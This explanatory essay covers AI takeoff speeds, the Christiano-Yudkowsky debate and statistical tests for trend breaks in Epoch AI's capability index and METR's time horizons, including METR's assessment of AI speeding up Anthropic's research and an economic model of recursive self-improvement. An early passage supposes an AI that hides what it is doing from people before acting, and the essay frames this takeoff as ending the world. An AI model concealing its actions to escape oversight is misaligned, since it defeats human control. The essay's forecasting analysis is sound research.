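Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagree about whether AI's impact will jump. Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

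In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as valuable. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing by an average of about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though it would be about five times as fast as growth in the past few decades.

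In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that weaker predecessors will come first but denies that they must have nearly as much impact. An almost-critical nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced hardly any power. DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might not act at all, whereas one that could hide everything might act immediately.

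He also thinks regulation and other bottlenecks will keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. He therefore expects growth of perhaps 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to bypass those bottlenecks abruptly ends the world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also interpret human evolution differently. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less impact on the world. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilization, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness, and useful qualities tend to improve steadily when people work on them. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain enabled it to master a huge range of new subjects, so a small change to an AI might do the same.

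AI Impacts' findings give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Jumps were more common in secondary features than in what people mainly wanted, as Christiano's argument implies. But people badly wanted to cross the Atlantic faster, and the speed of crossing still jumped when aircraft gained enough range. The ability to work without human supervision could be a similar threshold for AI. The nuclear bomb is a poor guide here because, as Grace points out, Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy concerns how quickly a reactor goes from nearly inert to highly reactive, not the jump in explosive power.

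If output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, Christiano will have been right. Continued growth of 3% or 4% a year wouldn't prove Yudkowsky right, because Christiano predicted the order of events, not their date. Useful but limited AI systems wouldn't settle the question either, since Yudkowsky expects those too. Their predictions differ only once AI can do most of the work in the economy. Christiano expects several years of very rapid growth at that stage, while Yudkowsky expects almost no warning in the growth figures.

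## How to test for a break in a trend

Testing whether a measured trend has already changed is easier than testing predictions about AI's future impact, because the competing curves give different values for the next few data points.

### What each curve predicts next

Suppose an index stood at 100, 110, 120 and 135 in years 0 to 3, and that every 10 points represent one doubling of the technology. Constant exponential growth would then be a straight line, but the index rose by 15 points in the last year instead of 10. The table shows how the series would continue under each of five explanations for the larger gain.

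| Explanation | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Yearly gains after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential, and the extra 5 points were noise | 140 | 150 | 160 | 10 |
| Level jump of 5 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 10 |
| Slope change to 15 a year | 150 | 165 | 180 | 15 |
| Smooth superexponential (best-fitting quadratic) | 151 | 170 | 192 | Keep growing |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 150 | 134 | 140 | 144 | Shrink toward zero |

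If noise typically moves a value by about 2 points, you can probably tell from the year 4 figure whether growth has sped up. You can't yet tell whether the speed-up was a break or part of a smooth curve, because those two predictions differ by only a point that year. They differ by 5 points in year 5 and by 12 in year 6.

### Known dates, unknown dates and extra parameters

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. You fit one straight line to all n points and add up the squared errors, which gives R1. You then fit separate lines before and after the date and add up their squared errors, which gives R2. The test statistic is

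F = ((R1 − R2)/2) / (R2/(n − 4))

The numerator is the improvement for each of the two extra coefficients, and the denominator is the remaining noise. With 20 points, R1 = 100 and R2 = 60, F is 20/3.75, or 5.3. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so this result would count as evidence of a break.

That threshold is too low if you tried many dates and kept the best. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it's still far above 5%. For a model with two coefficients and a lot of data, the threshold in standard tables rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9 when the date is unknown, so the F of 5.3 would no longer be enough. A series with a time trend needs somewhat different figures.

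A second approach charges each curve for its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n·ln(R/n) + k·ln(n)

where R is the curve's sum of squared errors and k is its number of parameters. The lower score wins. In the example, the two lines lower the first term by 10.2, and each extra parameter costs 3.0. If the date was known, there are two extra parameters and the BIC improves by 4.2. If you searched for the date, it counts as a third, and the improvement shrinks to 1.2.

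Both methods test a curve on data used to fit it. The alternative is to hold back the later points, fit each curve to the earlier ones and see which curve best predicts the points held back. A flexible curve that has been fitted to noise will usually predict badly. This method is closest to actual forecasting, but it needs enough data for both fitting and testing.

### A break in the ECI around April 2024

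Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out. Then it tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two straight segments that met at each date, and chose the date whose fit had the smallest squared error.

The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The bent line had a BIC of 47.0 and a single straight line had 50.4, which Epoch AI translates into odds of nearly 6 to 1 in favour of the bend. Epoch AI also redrew the data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of cases. A similar search in METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

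This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but not overwhelming. Some statisticians would count an extra parameter because the break date was found by searching, which would cut the gap in BIC from 3.4 to about 0.6. The date is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, so this analysis couldn't distinguish a break from smooth acceleration.

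### Five times as fast, or 90% faster

The same index can give a much larger speed-up. These are some of the record scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 update.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
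| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3.0 points a year. From o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 25.8 points in 21 months, or 14.9 points a year, almost five times as fast.

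The later pace is nearly the same as the 15.5 points a year in the analysis with the longer baseline. Almost all the difference comes from the earlier pace, which is 3.0 points a year when the baseline starts at GPT-4 and 8.3 with the longer baseline. Starting at GPT-4 includes a long lull but leaves out the steep rise before it. In the data that go back to 2021, the record rose from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and 125.8 for GPT-4 a year later. That is about 17 points a year, as fast as anything since. GPT-4 then kept the record for 352 days, by far the longest lead Epoch AI found.

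The longer baseline avoids this problem but depends on poorer data. Scores for models from before 2023 are based on few benchmarks, and Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI writes that its conclusions don't change substantially without those models. That is plausible for the conclusion that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up depends on where the baseline starts. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, so a factor of five is well outside it.

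### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, that compared eight curves on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

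For the mathematics index, Epoch AI applied the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the ECI to single questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−a·(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It estimated all three from the answers, which let it compare models that had taken different tests. The WeirdML index uses the same formula, adjusted for points that a model could get by guessing and for problems on which a perfect score is impossible.

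The table lists the eight curves in order of how fast they grow, where y is the measure and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two segments if BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² |
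| Power law | a + b·(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(c·t) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) |

The study uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows double exponentially. None of the eight is an S-curve, so the study didn't test for a gradual approach to a ceiling, though the optional break could reveal an abrupt slowdown.

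Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted held-out data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next score, fitted the curves again and repeated this until the data ran out. For the other measures, the first cutoff ranged from January 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI measured errors for the next model alone and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but it had decided beforehand that the six-month window would be the main target.

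To see whether its choices affected the result, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- all main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records

Epoch AI also removed one data point at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, to see which other curves could rank first. The main conclusions held in all four versions. Epoch AI describes the removal test as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best, not a formal test.

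The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line. Across the three, the best predictions came from fitting a separate line to reasoning models, with a jump in level and a slope two to three times as steep.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and the single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably, so it is weak evidence that progress on this kind of task stayed steady. It does show that a speed-up on the other three measures needn't apply to everything AI does, especially since those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

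### Why the split fits best and smooth curves come close

Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlapped for several months and scored differently. On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning, which scored 137.6. Its reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier. In a curve that depends only on the date, that 5-point difference can only be noise, while separate lines for the two kinds of model can account for it.

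Fitting separate lines can allow for a jump as well as a change in slope. In the September update, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for other models was at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The line for reasoning models then rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

This also helps explain why the earlier search put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. That search required the two segments to meet. The September 2024 lines don't meet in September, but if you extend the line for reasoning models backwards, it crosses the other in early February 2024. A fitted line that can bend but not jump will therefore tend to bend too early, even if nothing changed until September.

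Smooth curves fit almost as well as a broken line because the two differ little over a short record. If an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 a year for two more, the best-fitting quadratic is never more than 1.3 points away from it, which is less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. Extended beyond the data, the two curves differ by 2.8 points after six months, 5.6 after a year and 13.6 after two years. A six-month forecast can only just separate them, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact shape of the acceleration.

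The records since September 2024 give a better test, because a smooth curve should have kept getting steeper. The quadratic in the example would have been about 3 points a year steeper in the second half of that period than in the first. The index rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. That favours a single break, but only slightly, because with so few records the difference between the two slopes is uncertain by almost 3 points a year.

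Later records weakened the case for a single break. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. With those two scores included, the pace since GPT-5 is about 19 points a year.

### How soon a break would show

In the September update, Epoch AI made a rare forecast before the results were known. It extended the line for reasoning models to January 2027, with a range that should contain nine out of ten new records.

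| Model | Released | Forecast | 90% range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 |

Astra was above the line but well within the range, while Fable 5.2 was right at the upper edge. In the meantime, Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, so it's impossible to tell which side of the edge Fable 5.2 is on. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but point out that it's only one result.

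How long it takes to recognize a break depends on its size. Suppose scores typically scatter by 2 points around a trend of 15 points a year. A single score at least 5 points above the trend would then occur by chance about once in 160 models, so 5 points is a reasonable threshold. The time needed to open a gap that large is

years = 5/(new slope − old slope)

| New slope, points a year | 18 | 20 | 22.5 | 30 | 45 |
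|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the gap is 5 points | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

A doubling in the speed of progress would be visible in the index within about four months, but a speedup of a fifth, from 15 to 18 points a year, would take 20 months. Fitting a slope to all the new records, instead of waiting for one large gap from the old trend, doesn't help much with small changes. A new record has arrived about every seven weeks, so 20 months would bring about 12. The slope through those 12 points would still be uncertain by a little over 1 point a year, just precise enough to distinguish 18 from 15.

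A scatter of 2 points is a cautious assumption, because the records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 scattered around Epoch AI's line by only about 1.2 points. But errors in the scores add uncertainty, and the old slope is also an estimate, so real detection takes longer than the table shows. Ho and colleagues proposed using the method behind the ECI to detect accelerations, among other uses, since many people expect an acceleration if AI automates AI research. The index would be good at detecting a sudden doubling of the slope but poor at detecting an initial increase of a few percent.

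By this rule, Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over the forecast is large enough to take seriously. The next records should show whether it was a fluke, a jump in level or the start of a steeper trend. The best model in May 2027 should score about 175 if the score was a fluke and the old trend continues, about 181 if the level jumped, and about 188 if the slope has doubled.

### How break tests go wrong

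The most common mistake is to choose an explanation after seeing the data and then test it on the same data. Epoch AI's reasoning split has a milder version of this problem. The ECI test starts in June 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, so no forecaster could have chosen that curve then. Epoch AI chose it knowing that reasoning models existed and, from its earlier search, that progress had sped up in 2024. Testing on held-out data can't fully correct for using hindsight to choose the candidates. The forecasts for Astra and Fable 5.2 don't have this problem because Epoch AI made them before seeing the results.

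Record-only samples are another source of error, because a record-holder is more likely than other models to have had a lucky score. If several models are equally good and their scores scatter by 2 points, the best of two will score 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten will score 3.1 too high. An increase from two models to ten can therefore raise the record by 2 points without any model improving. Epoch AI also counts any lead as a record, however small, so GPT-5 Pro set one by scoring only 0.3 points more than GPT-5.

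Once one model has scored above the old trend, a record-only series also leaves out later models that only match the trend. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, almost exactly what the September line predicted. It isn't in the series, because Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 already had higher scores. The series therefore shows two results in a row above the line and omits the one on it. Including all the main releases, as Epoch AI did in one version of its April study, reduces this bias.

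Release dates can also create breaks. When the trend rises 14 points a year, delaying a model by three months lowers it by 3.5 points relative to the trend. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. Plotted at its release date, o3 was 1.4 points above Epoch AI's line, but at its announcement date it would have been 5.9 points above, enough to look like a break. The released version may also have been better than the announced one. Several small releases in one month can create a break too, because they count for more in a fit than a single large one. Epoch AI's daily series correct for the number of releases but not for delays.

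Finally, adding a benchmark can shift the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all ECI scores together. These shifts are usually small, but Claude Fable 5's score rose from 161.0 to 162.5 between two versions of the index in 2026, which is more than a month of progress at the current pace. A valid comparison must therefore use scores from the same version.

METR's switch to a larger set of tasks had a bigger effect, raising GPT-5's time horizon by 56%. Joining the old series to the new one at that point would add the equivalent of four and a half months of progress, at METR's original doubling time, even though the model hadn't changed. METR avoided this by also testing older models on the new tasks. Testing the same models on both old and new tasks will matter more as models become too capable for existing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities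 are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

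## Whether AI capabilities have sped up

Epoch AI found good evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024. Some researchers think it sped up again in late 2025, as developers came to rely on AI in their own research. The evidence for a second speed-up comes mostly from Anthropic's unpublished data, and public measures show a much smaller one.

### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026 METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled roughly every 200 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.5-fold, sevenfold and 17-fold a year. Shorter windows describe the recent pace better because they leave out the slower early years, but they contain fewer models, so one lucky score can change the result a lot.

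Comparing leading models in pairs shows roughly when the pace changed. The table uses the rounded horizons Lee lists, up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last horizon comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, which added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, which the table counts as 40 hours.

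| From | To | Rise in horizon | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, December 2024 | 4 to 40 minutes | 194 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 107 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 to 12 hours | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 12 to 40 hours | 121 |

The pace almost doubled after 2024 and has shown no clear trend since. The differences between the last three rows could easily be noise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the doubling time in the third row would be 247 days at the bottom of that range and 41 days at the top. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration over the previous few months might be a statistical artefact.

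Leaving out Opus 4.6 avoids most of this problem. From GPT-5 to Astra, the horizon doubled about every 105 days. METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks, and its previous change of task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%. Even an error that large would only move the doubling time to between 90 and 127 days. Faisal gives METR's new doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* had estimated the same pace from METR's January data. The time horizon therefore shows one speed-up but no sign of a second.

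### What METR's tasks can and can't measure

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the older set, which left little to show where its abilities ended. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. METR's logistic curve then converts the model's success rate on 16-hour tasks into a 50% horizon like this:

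| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, hours | 16 | 26 | 43 | 80 |

If the set contained ten tasks of that length, solving one more would raise the estimate by 60% to 90%. This is why METR could say little more about Claude Mythos Preview's horizon than that it was at least 16 hours.

The runs can also be hard to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs.

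The doubling times describe work that a computer can check. The November tasks extend the range, and some require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, according to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are no comparable results for older models on these tasks, so nobody can yet say how fast judgment is improving or whether the rate is increasing.

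Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and that it timed too few people from too narrow a circle, for the graph to mean much. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads "a work week" literally, but it matters less for judging speed. If METR's testers took three times as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be three times too long and the doubling time would be unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, which is possible because METR had to estimate how long people would take on its longest new tasks.

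### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's models improved along a straight line on its internal index, the AECI, until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Going by Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the old pace of a little under 16 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting two line segments that met at a chosen model. When they met at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When they met at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

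These numbers differ so much because both depend on the same high score. If a model scores J points above the old line, T years after the bend, a line drawn from the bend to that score has a slope of

new slope = old slope + J/T

A result five points above the line looks like an extra 13 points a year if the bend came four and a half months earlier, and an extra 30 if it came two months earlier. Moving the bend closer to the jump makes the speed-up look larger even though the model is the same. The 4.28-fold figure is therefore best ignored as an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

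Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the earlier trend line, as you'd expect if Mythos Preview had been a one-off. That doesn't settle the question, though, because a company doesn't intend every model it releases to beat its best one. On his blog thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

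### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Those models became part of the public evidence on 5 November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff surveys, and counts of the code each team produced. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

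METR fitted trends to the AECI scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani quote METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

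The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate also varies with the choice of method. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

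Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's later estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October.

Differences in how the models were dated could explain a small part of this. If METR plotted those models by the date they finished training and most older ones by release date, the new ones would appear too early. Plotting them two months early would add 2.6 points at the old pace. If that whole gain fell in the last year, steady progress would look 17% faster, far too little to explain a figure of 1.9.

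METR found a larger effect than researchers had predicted. In its report, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing amounts of compute. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

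### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't steepen the line. Gains depend roughly on the logarithm of compute, so compute could have steepened the line only by growing at a faster rate than before. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but METR found that the rate of growth hadn't increased.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain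 why it has lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A single breakthrough would cause only a one-time jump in the level, but a series of them could keep the slope high for a year, and a year is too short to rule out a lucky run.

Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had raised similar objections when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, criticizing an earlier survey's sample size and framing and citing its own research on how badly people estimate such effects.

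A calculation based on the amount of code gives a more modest figure. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asked how much more research that implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

Other standard formulas give values between 2.3 and 2.9. The lower figures come from assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The real uplift could be smaller if the new code is wordier or less useful than the old, or larger if AI also helps with work other than coding.

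Even a reliable 2.8 wouldn't mean Anthropic progresses 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If researchers and computing power mattered equally, and only researchers' output had grown, the same formula would give an overall speed-up of 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7. That's close to METR's estimate from test scores. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a large gain for each researcher can produce a much smaller one for the company.

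### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it.

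The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

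That analysis matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR published a review of Anthropic's August report on the same day as its own main assessment. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

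METR's estimate could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It could also be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. On this evidence, a doubling is a sensible central guess, but a speed-up of a third is hard to rule out.

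### The public index over the same months

If the whole industry had sped up by as much as METR's figure for Anthropic, the public ECI should show it. The highest score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 15.6 points a year. It then rose to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 about a year later, or 21.4 points a year, which is nearly 40% faster.

Almost all of that increase depends on the last two records. If you stop at Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the later pace is 16.9 points a year, 9% faster than before. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, which affects the comparison slightly. The ECI therefore shows a possible speed-up that began to appear only in September and is smaller than METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

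Time horizons show even less evidence of a speed-up. Between o1 and GPT-5, the doubling time was 107 days. If that rate had held until October 2025 and progress had then become 1.9 times as fast, the best horizon would have reached about 270 hours, or nearly seven work weeks, by September 2026. The reported horizon for Astra is about one work week.

If Anthropic has sped up without a matching change in the public figures, one possible reason is that the indices contain different tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's index. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding skill matters more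 for AI's ability to improve AI.

The public series also tracks the best model from any company, whereas METR studied only one company. Suppose a company was 8 points behind the leader in October 2025 and caught up a year later, while the leader gained 15 points. The company would have gained 23 points, about 1.5 times as many as the leader, even though the frontier had advanced no faster than before. This would also fit METR's concern about Anthropic's slow early growth.

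Finally, the public sees new models only after a delay between training and release. If the delay is constant, it doesn't change the slope of public scores, but it postpones any bend. If Anthropic's internal models began improving faster during the summer, the change would start to appear in public scores in the autumn. The high scores of Astra and Fable 5.2 fit that explanation, though Astra comes from a different company and two scores could be a coincidence.

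### A smooth curve or a second break

Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with a steadily rising slope. If the slope of the AECI had increased by the same amount every month from March 2024 to October 2026, it would have had to rise fivefold for the average pace of the last 12 months to be 1.9 times that of the first 19. By October 2025, the slope would already have been about three and a half times its starting value. Even with a speed-up of 1.5 times, the bottom of METR's interval, it would have nearly doubled by that month.

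Anthropic's scores for that period instead lay close to a straight line. The public index also rose at a constant rate between September 2024 and mid-2026. A break therefore fits both series better than a gradual bend, though a curve that stayed almost straight for two years and then turned sharply upward would look the same until more data arrived.

There may have been two breaks, one in 2024, when developers trained models to reason, and one at Anthropic in late 2025. The first appears in several public measures of models from several companies, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from one company's index. A long acceleration made of separate steps would also produce two increases in a row, but two are too few to show whether a third will follow.

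### When faster research keeps getting faster

Better AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop. In July METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new economic model of this distinction. The difference shows up in the ideas production function, which gives AI's growth rate as c·S^a·A^(−b), where S is research effort, A is the level of AI, a is the return to effort and b is how much harder ideas get to find as A rises.

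Suppose research effort grows by half each year, a is 1 and progress is steady. A new coding tool then doubles everyone's output once. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, but researchers also use up ideas twice as fast, so the advantage fades.

| Years after the tool arrives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, compared with before | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These figures are the same for any b above 0. To keep progress at twice the old pace, research effort would have to multiply by 2.25 every year instead of 1.5. So if Anthropic did progress almost twice as fast for a full year, AI's contribution was probably growing during that year. METR reached the same conclusion from its own evidence. That growth still isn't a self-sustaining loop, because people also kept buying more compute and deciding how to use it.

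Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to the AI's level, A. The growth rate then becomes c·A^(a−b). Progress keeps accelerating only if a is greater than b, because the extra effort from better AI then outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% more time, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

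The condition is harder to meet when research also needs computing power for experiments. If half of effective effort comes from AI and half from computing power, and the supply of computing power doesn't grow, doubling A multiplies effort by only 1.4. Acceleration then requires half of a to be greater than b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, progress doesn't accelerate, although it did with the same numbers when AI supplied all the effort. A growing supply of computing power would add to progress, but that growth would have to come from outside the loop or be funded by revenue from better AI.

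Whether real AI research meets the condition depends largely on b, which differs widely between other fields. In chipmaking, each doubling of density required only 14% more research effort than the last. If AI research is similar, progress would speed up if each doubling of AI's level added a little more than 14% to total research effort. In the US economy, each doubling of productivity required about six times the research effort of the last. If AI research is more like that, even an AI that did twice as much research after every doubling would fall far short of speeding up progress.

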